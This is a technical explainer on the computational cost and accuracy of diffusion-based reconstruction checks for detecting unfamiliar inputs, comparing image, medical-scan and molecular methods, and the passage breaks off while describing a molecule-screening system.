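# The computational cost of diffusion-based reconstruction as a run-time safety check

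## How a diffusion model checks an input, and how the cost is counted

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from data. It can produce a new image, molecule or sound by starting from pure noise and running many times. It can also rebuild a real input that has had some noise mixed in. Because the network has learned only from its training data, the rebuilt version drifts towards what that data looked like. The model can therefore be used as a check, since the more closely the rebuilt version matches the original, the more likely the input is to be of a familiar kind. This check takes a lot of computation because every removal of noise is a full pass through a large network. A single input can take anything from tens to thousands of passes, many of which have to run one after another.

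### What a run-time check looks for

A run-time check tests each input while a system is in use, before or while the main model acts on that input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats such checks as fault-tolerance mechanisms that supplement the developers' testing before release. Some checks use the main model's internal activations or output, so they have to wait for the model to produce them. Reconstruction needs only the input, so it can run first and keep a bad input from reaching the main model, but running it first adds its full running time to the response time.

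The most common targets are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data the main model learned from, such as an X-ray sent to a model trained only on CT scans. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution. OOD inputs matter because neural networks can give confident answers even far outside the training distribution, according to *TERMon* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI in small devices. Checks also look for adversarial inputs, which someone has altered so that the model misclassifies them while they still look harmless to a person. Other checks look for images generated by another AI system, for example to screen uploads for fakes. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) remarked that generated images at the time had subtle flaws that made them detectable, and that better generators might make detection harder.

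Dario and colleagues, following earlier work, regard OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for error detection, since a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones. They count adversarial inputs among the familiar inputs that cause failures, because the alteration is too slight to move the image out of the training distribution.

Other checks need much less computation. In an experiment on finding runways in landing images, Dario and colleagues computed four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and flagged the image if any of them fell in the extreme tails of the training values. This takes almost no computation and can catch fog or a badly exposed camera, but it can't detect that a normally lit image shows the wrong thing. Detecting that requires a method complex enough to interpret the image's content, which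 is the argument for using a diffusion model despite the extra computation.

### Adding noise and removing it

Most diffusion-based checks build on the recipe of Ho and colleagues, which goes by the initials of their title, DDPM. Write x_0 for the original input, a list of numbers such as pixel values. The noise level t runs from 0 (no noise) to T (practically nothing but noise), and T is usually 1,000. The noised version at level t is

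x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is random Gaussian noise of the same shape as the input, and ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar") is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. ᾱ_t is the product of the factors α_s = 1 − β_s up to step t, where β_s is the small amount of noise added at step s. Ho and colleagues increased β linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With these values, the weight of the original, √ᾱ_t, is about 0.95 at t = 100, 0.28 at t = 500 and 0.006 at t = 1,000.

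The formula gives the noised input at any noise level directly, without a neural network, so t = 900 takes exactly as much arithmetic as t = 10.

Going back is another matter. The network, written ε_θ, takes the noisy x_t together with t and estimates the noise in it. One denoising step uses that estimate to move to a slightly cleaner version:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t · z

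The last term adds back a little fresh random noise z, scaled by σ_t. Nearly all the computation goes into ε_θ(x_t, t). Computing it once takes one forward pass through the denoising network, called a network evaluation. Papers report the count of these as the number of function evaluations (NFE).

The same formula shows why the steps must run in sequence. Each step takes the previous step's output as its input, so the network cannot compute x_499 until it has x_500. An input noised to t = 250 therefore needs 250 evaluations in a row, and one noised to t = 1,000 needs 1,000.

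Why not go back in one jump? It is possible. Rearranging the noising formula, with the network's estimate in place of the true noise, gives a direct guess at the original:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

But this guess is roughly an average of all the originals that could have produced the noisy image, so it is blurred, and it gets worse as the noise grows. On test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Ho and colleagues measured a typical error of about 12 brightness levels out of 255 for guesses from around t = 100, 38 from t = 500 and 68 from t = 900. The long chain of steps instead produces one sharp, realistic image, with the large shapes appearing first and the details last.

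### Why a bad reconstruction is informative

Before diffusion models, reconstruction checks usually used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input through a narrow middle layer and then expands it again. The narrow layer has room only for patterns that are common in the training data, so the network should reconstruct an unfamiliar input badly. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) explains that the layer's width is difficult to choose. If the layer is too narrow, the network reconstructs even normal inputs badly, and if it is too wide, the network learns to copy anything. The width is part of the network's design, so changing it means training another network.

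In a diffusion model, the noise determines how much information about the input reaches the network. With little noise, nearly every detail survives in x_t, so the network has little to fill in and reconstructs both familiar and unfamiliar inputs accurately. With a lot of noise, hardly any detail survives, and the network produces a plausible new image that differs from the original even when the original was normal. *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models* (Demircan-Tureyen, Lucka and van Leeuwen, 2024) describes this as a trade-off between realism and faithfulness. The reconstruction error separates normal from abnormal inputs only at intermediate noise levels. The advantage over an autoencoder is that the operator can choose the noise level for each input without retraining.

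Graham and colleagues illustrated that middle range by training a model on photographs of house numbers and using it to reconstruct various images. Other house numbers still resembled their originals after noising to t = 500 or 600. Faces, everyday objects and flipped house numbers began to differ from their originals after t = 100, and by t = 400 they bore almost no resemblance to them. Above roughly t = 700, the output was mostly new content rather than a reconstruction of the input. These images were only 32 pixels square, and results on medical scans in the same study suggest that the useful range extends to higher t for larger images. A higher starting level means a longer chain and so more computation.

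No single noise level worked well for every pair of datasets tested. The method therefore rebuilds each input several times, from different noise levels, and combines the reconstruction errors.

This check works only if the model reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, which is usually the case but not guaranteed. Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues worked with simulated CT scans of handwritten digits, and used the scan measurements to guide the denoising so that the reconstruction stayed consistent with them. Sometimes this guidance also helped the model reconstruct unfamiliar digits well, which makes them harder to detect.

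### Skipping steps

The procedure that chooses which denoising steps to take, and how to combine them, is the sampler. DDPM's own sampler visits every noise level and adds random noise at each. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also works with a deterministic sampler, DDIM, which can skip most of the levels. At each step DDIM makes the direct guess x̂_0 and then mixes the estimated noise back in at some lower level s:

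x_s = √ᾱ_s · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_s) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

Nothing requires s to be t − 1. It can be t − 20, and then a 1,000-step chain becomes a 50-step one.

As the number of steps is cut, image quality falls slowly at first and then steeply. Song and colleagues scored images generated from a CIFAR-10 model by Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical distance from real images where lower is better. With the randomness removed from sampling, the scores were 4.04 with 1,000 steps, 4.16 with 100, 4.67 with 50, 6.84 with 20 and 13.36 with 10. The score at 10 steps was 41.07 when the randomness was left in. Their method is still in ordinary use. *MAGiDiff* (2026), a paper on images of the Sun, gives about 50 steps as an example of a replacement for the usual 1,000 or so.

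Image quality is not detection accuracy, though. What matters to a check is the gap between the errors on normal inputs and the errors on abnormal ones, and a coarse sampler adds errors of its own to both. Song and colleagues give some idea of the size of these. They ran DDIM in reverse to turn test images into noise, then forwards to recover them, and the mean squared error (with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1) was 0.014 with 10 steps each way, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1,000. In terms of a typical pixel, that is an error of about 12% of the brightness range at 10 steps and about 1% at 1,000. An unfamiliar input has to stand out against that background. (Encoding an image in this deterministic way is not free, incidentally. It takes as many evaluations as decoding, whereas adding random noise takes none.)

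Distillation can shorten the chain further, but it requires training a new model to reproduce many steps in one or a few.

### Counting the cost

The cost of a check is then a product of three numbers:

work per input = reconstructions × steps per reconstruction × cost of one evaluation

Where the reconstructions differ in length, their steps add up. Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues rebuilt each image from 12 noise levels between t = 150 and t = 920, with a sampler that takes one step for every ten levels. Their chains therefore ran from 15 steps to 92, and the total was 642 evaluations. (Without a fast sampler, and with 100 starting levels, the scheme they adapted would need 50,500.)

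Running time depends on more than the total number of evaluations, because separate reconstructions do not depend on each other. Graham and colleagues point out that different chains can run in parallel, although the steps within a chain cannot. With enough processors, the 642 evaluations take about as long as the 92 in the longest chain.

*Parallel Sampling of Diffusion Models* (Shih, Belkhale and colleagues, 2023) reports timings for Stable Diffusion v2, a widely used image generator, on A100 graphics processors (GPUs). A 1,000-step chain took 50.0 seconds and a 50-step chain took 2.6 seconds, or about 0.05 seconds per step. The table uses that figure throughout, including for the autoencoder's single pass, which would probably be faster in practice.

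| Check on one input | Total evaluations | Longest chain | Processor time | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 1 | 1 | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| One 1,000-step reconstruction | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 s | 50 s |
| Ten 1,000-step reconstructions | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 s | 50 s |
| Ten 50-step reconstructions | 500 | 50 | 25 s | 2.5 s |

The last column assumes a processor for every chain. Ten reconstructions can finish as quickly as one, but somebody still pays for ten.

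Latency is the delay for one input, and throughput is the number of inputs a system handles per unit of time. A system can have high throughput and still have high latency. Ho and colleagues generated 256 small images as a single batch in 17 seconds, on hardware they compare to eight V100 GPUs. That is a throughput of 15 images a second, but no image was ready until the 17 seconds were up. Only throughput matters for an overnight scan of an archive, whereas a car needs low latency. Graham and colleagues consider their method better suited to medical imaging, where an answer within minutes may be acceptable, than to driving.

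Measured times fit the formula fairly well. Song and colleagues report that generating 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels took around 20 hours on one GPU with DDPM and less than a minute with a GAN, an older kind of generator that needs only one pass per image. The ratio is above 1,200, not far from the 1,000 expected from the step count alone. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, they put the time at nearly 1,000 hours, or 72 seconds an image. The number of steps is the same, so the increase comes entirely from the third factor, the computation needed for one evaluation.

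The rule that a chain cannot run in parallel has a partial exception. Shih and colleagues guess all the states in a stretch of the chain at once, evaluate the network on all of them in parallel, correct the guesses and repeat until they settle. This cut the 50.0 seconds to 14.6 with no measurable loss of quality, but it needed several GPUs and raised the number of evaluations from 1,000 to 2,504, since the early guesses are partly wasted. Shih and colleagues advise against the method for users with limited compute who want throughput. *PCM* (2025), a later paper on the same idea, reports that the iteration often converges slowly in practice.

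### Measuring accuracy

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, here some function of the reconstruction error, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The usual summary of accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A value far below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give normal inputs higher scores than abnormal ones. In the tests of Graham and colleagues, an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 photographs had an AUROC of 0.032 when the abnormal images were house numbers. House numbers have simpler textures, so the autoencoder reconstructed them better than it did CIFAR-10 photographs.

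A working system needs a threshold. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of normal inputs that the check flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of abnormal inputs. Lower is better, and a detector that cannot tell normal inputs from abnormal ones scores about 0.95.

Papers on images often use the same name, usually shortened to FPR95, for a different measure. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats in-distribution inputs as "positive", so its figure is the share of OOD inputs the check accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, follows the same convention. Readers have to look up which definition applies, because a rate of 0.30 means many false alarms under one and many missed inputs under the other.

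The choice between AUROC and a fixed operating point can change which detector looks best, though perhaps not often. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, compared detectors on nine kinds of anomaly. The same detector scored best on both measures for eight of them, but for the ninth, the detector with the fewest false positives at a 95% true positive rate had a lower AUROC than another detector.

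## Reconstructing each image from many noise levels

The detector of Graham and colleagues, which later papers call DDPM-OOD, uses a hundred noise levels instead of choosing one. This makes it very accurate on some kinds of unfamiliar image but also very slow. Much of the later work on such detectors aims to keep the accuracy with less denoising.

### From a hundred reconstructions to one score

The check makes a hundred copies of the input, adds noise to them, one to each noise level from t = 10 to t = 1,000 in steps of 10, and fully denoises every copy. It then measures how far each reconstruction is from the original, using both the mean squared error (MSE) between the pixels and LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS passes both images through an existing image classifier and compares the activations inside it. It agrees well with human judgements of how similar two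 images look.

This gives 200 distances, and they are on very different scales. A reconstruction from t = 900 differs a lot from the original whatever the input was, so in a plain average it would swamp the more informative reconstruction from t = 300. Graham and colleagues therefore turn each distance d into a Z-score:

z = (d − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same distance, at the same noise level, over a validation set of normal images. A Z-score of 3 means the reconstruction is three standard deviations worse than average for that noise level. The anomaly score is the average of all 200 Z-scores. Combining the distances with a one-class support vector machine or a Gaussian mixture model did worse, apparently because these more elaborate methods overfitted to noisy measurements.

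Setting this up takes only normal images. Nobody has to label them or to guess what the abnormal ones will look like.

### Where the evaluations go

With DDPM's own sampler, a copy noised to level t needs t denoising steps, so the total is

10 + 20 + 30 + … + 1,000 = 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 50,500 evaluations

To shorten the chains, Graham and colleagues used a faster sampler called PLMS (pseudo linear multi-step). PLMS combines the network's newest noise estimate with its estimates from the previous few steps, which lets it take longer steps without losing much quality. They set it to go from t = 1,000 to 0 in 100 steps. The least noisy copy then needs one step and the noisiest needs 100, so the total falls to 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps.

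*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026), a paper on a newer detector, timed a reduced version of DDPM-OOD on an A100 GPU, one image at a time. Each image took 350 evaluations and 3.62 seconds, or about 10 milliseconds per evaluation. At that rate, 50,500 evaluations would take nearly nine minutes and 5,050 would take 52 seconds. If all the chains ran in parallel, the delay would be the time taken by the longest chain, about one second for its 100 steps.

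Using fewer reconstructions also reduces computation. Graham and colleagues tried keeping every fourth starting level, every eighth and so on, and also tried leaving out the highest levels. The table shows the effect on average AUROC over their 15 pairs of image datasets, where one point is 0.01. They state the losses for 25 and 13 reconstructions, and the other losses are averages of their results for the separate pairs. The longest chains are worked out from the totals. For example, 1,225 is the sum 1 + 5 + 9 + … + 97, so the longest chain has 97 steps.

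| Highest starting level | Reconstructions | Total evaluations | Longest chain | Mean AUROC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1,000 | 100 | 5,050 | 100 | none |
| t = 1,000 | 25 | 1,225 | 97 | 0.58 points |
| t = 1,000 | 13 | 637 | 97 | 1.49 points |
| t = 1,000 | 7 | 343 | 97 | about 3.1 points |
| t = 1,000 | 4 | 196 | 97 | about 6.5 points |
| t = 600 | 12 | 342 | 56 | about 1.7 points |
| t = 400 | 10 | 190 | 37 | about 2.5 points |

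Going from 100 reconstructions to 13 removes seven-eighths of the computation for a loss of 1.49 points, which looks like a good trade. However, it hardly changes the longest chain of sequential steps, so an operator with plenty of parallel hardware would get an answer no sooner.

Lowering the highest starting level reduces both the total number of evaluations and the length of the longest chain. With about 340 evaluations, starting no higher than t = 600 loses roughly half as much accuracy as spreading the same number over the whole range, and the longest chain is 56 steps instead of 97.

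Some of the results behind these averages changed a lot, however. With ten reconstructions from t = 400 or below, the AUROC of a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 0.685 to 0.491, no better than guessing, when the abnormal images were faces. The AUROC of a model trained on house numbers rose from 0.582 to 0.627 when the abnormal images were upside-down house numbers. An operator who doesn't know what kind of abnormal input to expect can't tell in advance which of these changes will matter. The best cut-off is probably higher for larger images.

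### How accurate it is

Graham and colleagues trained one model on each of four datasets: greyscale pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, celebrity faces and house numbers. They tested the clothing model on handwritten digits and each of the other three models on the other two colour datasets. They also tested every model on flipped versions of its own training data, for a total of 15 pairs of training and test datasets. DDPM-OOD did better than the previous best unsupervised method on 13 of them. That earlier method scores an image by several statistics from another kind of generative model.

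The results ranged from perfect to no better than chance. A model trained on faces separated them from house numbers with an AUROC of 1.00. A model trained on CIFAR-10 separated its photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.032 for an autoencoder. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from faces was 0.685, lower than the autoencoder's 0.753. For mirror images of faces and of CIFAR-10 photographs, it was about 0.50. This last result is arguably not a failure, since a mirrored face is still an ordinary face.

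Using a hundred noise levels adds less accuracy than the design suggests. Graham and colleagues also tested a single reconstruction from t = 250 with MSE as the only measure, and its AUROC averages 0.67 over the 15 pairs. A hundred reconstructions with MSE alone average 0.72, and adding LPIPS raises that to 0.79. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the three figures are 0.378, 0.402 and 0.979, so nearly all the improvement came from adding LPIPS. LPIPS needs one pass through a small classifier for each reconstruction, while the reconstruction needs about 50 passes on average through a much larger network. However, LPIPS alone doesn't work on every pair. On CIFAR-10 against faces, it scored 0.505, while MSE scored 0.703.

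The medical results are more consistent. The images came from six classes (hand X-ray, chest X-ray, abdominal CT, chest CT, head CT and breast MRI), at 64×64 and 128×128 pixels. Graham and colleagues trained a model on each class in turn and treated the other five as abnormal. The AUROC was never below 0.993. However, telling a hand X-ray from a head CT is an easy task, and an autoencoder with an added distance measure on its internal features reached at least 0.936 on every class with far less computation. For a hospital, the few extra points from the hundred reconstructions may well be worth a wait of minutes.

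Even in medicine, the computation required led later users to make fewer reconstructions. Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2023), in *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adapted DDPM-OOD for a competition on brain MRI and abdominal CT scans. They reconstructed each scan from a single level, t = 200, because higher levels erased too much of the anatomy and made the reconstruction time "unacceptably long". Their network processed 2D slices, and a scan has 256 of them, so reconstructing one scan once takes 51,200 network evaluations if the sampler skips no steps. A GPU can process the slices in batches, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

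This version reliably detected blurred scans and scans with uneven brightness. On the normal validation scans, it raised no false alarms for brains and few for abdomens. It did badly on scans with stretched anatomy, blacked-out slices or patches swapped between locations. Huijben and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of anatomical awareness and suggest networks that process the scan in three dimensions. They also call real-time detection essential and want future work to prioritize speed.

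### Masking parts of the image instead

Another way to make the model reconstruct an image is to delete part of it. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called Lift, Map, Detect (LMD). LMD lays an 8-by-8 checkerboard over the image, removes half the squares and uses a diffusion model trained on normal images to fill them in. On the next attempt it removes the other half. After ten attempts, the anomaly score is the median LPIPS distance between the reconstructions and the original. The median helps because inpainting is random, and the model sometimes fills in a normal image badly or an abnormal one well.

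An ordinary diffusion model can do this without retraining. The chain starts from pure noise over the whole image. After each denoising step, the method replaces the kept squares with the same squares from the original image, noised to the current level. The model therefore always has correct surroundings from which to fill in the missing squares, and the last step produces a complete image.

Inpainting takes a lot of computation because every attempt starts at t = 1,000, whereas a copy noised to t = 250 needs only a quarter of the full chain. Ten attempts of 1,000 steps require 10,000 evaluations, and Javid and colleagues measured 190.85 seconds for one image. The ten attempts can run in parallel, but each still has 1,000 sequential steps, which would take about 19 seconds at the same speed. DDPM-OOD with PLMS needs half as many evaluations in total, and its longest chain is a tenth as long.

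On 12 pairs of small-image datasets, Liu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.907, against 0.833 for the best of seven older methods. Repeating the attempt helped most at first, and the gain levelled off at around ten attempts. Larger images may need fewer. A single attempt reached 0.991 in a test with 256-by-256-pixel faces as the normal images and photographs of other subjects as the abnormal ones, although that test used only 100 images from each set.

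Liu and colleagues also replaced the masking with plain noise, adding it up to t = 500 and denoising ten times. This should take about half as many evaluations as masking. The AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.976 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and from 0.992 to 0.941 on clothing against handwritten digits. DDPM-OOD achieved almost the same AUROC as the noising version on the CIFAR-10 pair, using a hundred noise levels. The noising version used only one level but measured the error with LPIPS, which supports the suspicion that the measure matters more than the number of levels on this pair.

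Both pixel methods perform poorly when the abnormal images look broadly like the normal ones. The usual test is CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with different object categories. LMD's AUROC on this test was 0.607. When Liu and colleagues compared the original and the reconstruction using features from a stronger pretrained network, the AUROC rose to 0.713. An older method that measures only how unusual the image's features are, without any reconstruction, scored 0.806.

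Liu and colleagues say that LMD is hard to use for real-time detection because it needs many iterations. They hoped that faster samplers, some of which need only 10 to 20 steps, would help. Ten attempts of 20 steps would take 200 evaluations, a fiftieth of the original number, but they did not test how accurate the check would be with that few.

### Reconstructing a compressed scan

Faster samplers reduce the number of steps. Each step can also take less compute if the model denoises something smaller than the image.

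Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2023) applied this method to head CT scans with more than six million volume elements each in *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models*. A separately trained encoder first compresses the scan to a grid that is 512 or 4,096 times smaller in the usual settings. The diffusion model adds noise to the grid at 50 different levels and denoises each version with 100-step PLMS, which takes about 2,500 evaluations in total. A decoder then expands each result back to a full scan, which the check compares with the original. All the models they tested ran in under 30 seconds, which they consider feasible in a clinic.

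With either of those two compression levels, the check perfectly separated head CT scans from ten other kinds of medical scan. It also caught most of the simulated processing errors, but its detection of left-to-right flips (0.59 to 0.61) and very slight added noise was close to chance.

With weaker compression, by a factor of 64, the AUROC fell to 0.035 for MRI scans of the hippocampus and 0.003 for head scans scaled to 1% of their proper brightness. The detector had ranked almost every one of these as more normal than the real head scans. Both kinds of scan are nearly black. Graham and colleagues think that the same amount of noise hides less in a larger grid, so the model could reconstruct the dark scans with low error from many starting levels. They planned to adjust the noise to the size of the grid. Anyone who changes the resolution of a working check to save time or gain detail may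 need to change the noise levels too.

### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

A decoder that restores the full image is itself a cost, and a check has no use for a finished picture. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, leave it out. Their method converts the image into a short list of features and does everything else with the list:

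1. An encoder processes the image once. It is EfficientNet-b4, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
2. The method takes the encoder's activations at five depths, from early layers that respond to edges and textures to later ones that respond to parts of objects. It averages each activation map over all positions in the image, rescales the results and joins them into a single vector of 720 numbers.
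3. It adds noise to this vector and has a small diffusion network, trained on the vectors of normal images, reconstruct the original.
4. It measures the similarity between the original and reconstructed features at each of the five depths and averages the results. Low similarity means a high anomaly score.

The diffusion network is a stack of 16 blocks built from plain linear layers. Its shorter input explains little of the saving in computation, since a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is only 3,072 numbers. More of the saving probably comes from the network's simplicity, because a pixel denoiser has to apply its filters at every position in the image. Reconstruction also takes at most about ten steps, because accuracy was best when the noise went up to about level 3 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

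In their tests with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the feature method checked 999 images a second, about 88 times as many as DDPM-OOD's 11.4. Its average AUROC over seven abnormal datasets was 0.997, compared with 0.782 for DDPM-OOD.

The timings also show that diffusion accounts for little of the remaining computing time. In a separate set of tests, Yang and colleagues ran the same encoder as an ordinary classifier and scored images by its confidence, processing 1,060 images a second. The diffusion check processed 961 a second. From these rates, the encoder takes 0.94 milliseconds an image and all the denoising adds 0.1.

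The accuracy comparison needs more care. Five of the seven abnormal datasets consist of greyscale letters, digits or clothing, which should be easy to tell apart from colour photographs, although DDPM-OOD's AUROC was only 0.359 on one set of handwritten characters. The encoder also had a large advantage because it was pretrained on ImageNet, while the pixel model had seen only CIFAR-10. A good part of the improvement did not depend on diffusion. When Yang and colleagues gave the same 720 features to a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generative model that needs a single pass, it averaged 0.968 and was slightly faster. A plain autoencoder on the same features averaged only 0.812, so the features are not enough without a decent model of how normal ones are distributed.

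The lead shrinks on harder pairs. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the feature method scored 0.856 and DDPM-OOD scored 0.824 in the same tests. With the two datasets swapped, the feature method fell to 0.646, still above the 0.568 that LMD had reported.

### What the encoder may discard

A check on features can only detect what the encoder preserves. Yang and colleagues consider this a strength because the model doesn't have to handle details irrelevant to what the image shows, but they acknowledge that the method depends on the encoder's quality. Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on how the main model will use the image, and an encoder trained to name everyday objects has no information about that use.

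The clearest loss is position, because the method averages each activation map over the whole image and so records roughly how much of a pattern there is but not where. If someone swaps two patches of a scan, most of those averages should barely change, except for the effect of the new edges. The pixel-level check of Huijben and colleagues already failed on swapped patches, and there is no reason to expect pooled features to do better. Yang and colleagues tested on photographs, digits and textures, but not on medical scans or damaged images.

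The feature method may also lose fine texture, although the evidence is thin. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and house numbers as the abnormal data, its AUROC was 0.939, below the 0.985 reported for LMD. Switching the encoder to ResNet50 lowered the AUROC to 0.897, but the two encoders were closer when averaged over six abnormal datasets, at 0.972 and 0.959.

Yang and colleagues show the mistakes one would expect from a summary of this kind. The check accepted abnormal images of cars and ships, which are also categories in CIFAR-10, and others whose colours resembled those of the normal images. It rejected normal images with heavy shadows and little recognisable content. With 100 ImageNet categories as the normal data, the check's AUROC was about 0.98 on three of the four abnormal datasets but 0.85 on photographs of plants and animals, where a conventional classifier-based check scored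 0.90.

The compressed-scan method of 2023 is safer in this respect. It decodes the result and compares it with the original scan, so anything the encoder drops appears as an error. Normal scans also have this error, and it can hide a small abnormality, but a large defect cannot disappear just because the encoder cannot represent it. The feature method is faster partly because it skips this comparison.

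### Where these detectors stand in 2026

Reconstruction in its original form is no longer the leading approach. On 12 pairs of small-image datasets, Javid and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.817 for DDPM-OOD and 0.771 for LMD. The best earlier method was *EigenScore* (2025), which scores how uncertain the network's denoising predictions are, with 0.838. Their own detector, DUO, reached 0.897. (Such re-tests do not always agree with the original papers. LMD's figure for CIFAR-100 against house numbers was 0.985 in its own paper and 0.748 here.)

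DUO still uses reconstruction error, but it replaces the chain of denoising steps with the one-jump guess x̂_0, made at five low noise levels from t = 10 to t = 150. This takes five evaluations, and another 192 measure how strongly the network's internal activations respond to tiny changes in the input. All 197 can run in parallel, and the check takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 3.62 for DDPM-OOD. The one-jump guess is blurred, but it is evidently good enough when combined with the activation measurement.

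The reason for wanting a second signal is that reconstruction error can be misleading even with a perfect network. Javid and colleagues prove that, for one-jump guesses at a given noise level,

mean error on abnormal inputs − mean error on normal inputs = difference in difficulty + mismatch

The mismatch term is the penalty for denoising abnormal inputs with a model of normal ones, and it is never negative. The difference in difficulty compares how hard each kind of input would be to denoise with a model trained on that kind. If the abnormal inputs are much simpler, this difference is negative and can outweigh the mismatch term. The detector then ranks the abnormal inputs as more normal than the normal inputs, which fits what happened with the nearly black scans.

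They give an example in which all normal data lies on two parallel sheets and the abnormal data lies halfway between them. Heavy noise hides which sheet an input came from, so the network's best estimate is the midpoint. That estimate is nearly right for the abnormal inputs and wrong for all the normal ones. Running the full chain would not solve the problem, because it would put many normal inputs on the wrong sheet, twice as far from their original positions as any abnormal input could end up. Adding more reconstructions from high noise levels only repeats the error.

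The results for DUO are also inconclusive. Its AUROC was 0.876 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where DDPM-OOD scored 0.618, but only 0.544 on CIFAR-100 against faces. Its main comparison also omits the feature-level method of Yang and colleagues, so it is not clear which of the two a designer should choose. DUO needs a diffusion model trained on the normal images but no outside encoder. The feature-level method is probably much faster, but the timings are not directly comparable because one paper timed single images and the other timed large batches.

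Other recent work also moves away from denoising. *InvAD* (2025) attributes the poor balance between speed and accuracy to denoising in pixel space, and scores how typical an input looks after noising in a compressed space. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes a similar shift in medical imaging towards methods that use the noising direction without reconstructing the input.

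Reconstruction remains competitive in factory inspection. *Dual Prototype-Conditioned Diffusion Model for Scalable Multi-Class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) guides the reconstruction with stored reference patterns called prototypes. Its detector processes about 101 images a second on average over five datasets. Three earlier diffusion detectors were between 9.5 and 25.4 times slower, at roughly 4 to 11 images a second. Two detectors that don't use diffusion were faster than all four.

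## Screening molecules against stored prototypes

Drug researchers use machine learning to predict which molecules in a large collection are worth testing in the laboratory. A diffusion model could check each molecule before the predictor uses it, but a collection can hold a million candidates, so even a few denoising steps per molecule would take a lot of computation. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing OOD Detection in Molecular Graphs*, removed denoising from the check. Their diffusion model generates reference molecules, called prototypes, in advance, and the check compares each new molecule with them.

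### Why a screening pool needs a check

A misleading prediction can lead a laboratory to pursue molecules that don't work and delay the discovery of ones that do. Shen and colleagues give the example of a model trained on drugs that stop Gram-negative bacteria. If the pool being screened also contains drugs against Gram-positive bacteria, which work by a different mechanism, the model's predictions for those drugs may be worthless.

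Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* that real applications often involve molecules far from the training data. According to *BOOM*, a benchmark by Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, finding new molecules requires accurate predictions about OOD ones, which current models struggle to make. A flag therefore means that the prediction needs more caution or a laboratory test, not simply that the molecule should be discarded.

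Chemists can already measure how similar two molecules are with little computation. A common method compares fingerprints, which record the small substructures each molecule contains. But *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods* points out that new compounds tend to have almost no fingerprint similarity to known ones, so the method isn't much use for measuring how unfamiliar they are.

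Shen and colleagues treat a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Table A records which atoms share a bond, and table X describes each atom. The detector is separate from the property predictor, so adding it doesn't affect the predictions. Earlier graph detectors usually modified the predictor, which could make it less accurate on normal molecules.

### Reconstructing every molecule

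The first system, GR-MOOD, applies the usual reconstruction check to molecules. It uses GDSS, an existing diffusion model for graphs, trained on about 113,000 small organic molecules from the QM9 dataset and then fine-tuned on the normal training molecules. The system adds noise to the atoms and bonds of each new molecule and denoises them step by step. One network denoises the atoms and another denoises the bonds, so each step takes two network evaluations.

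Another network, trained on normal molecules, then turns the original and the reconstruction into lists of numbers called embeddings, z and ẑ. The score is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction:

sim = (z · ẑ) / (‖z‖ ‖ẑ‖)

A low similarity suggests an OOD molecule.

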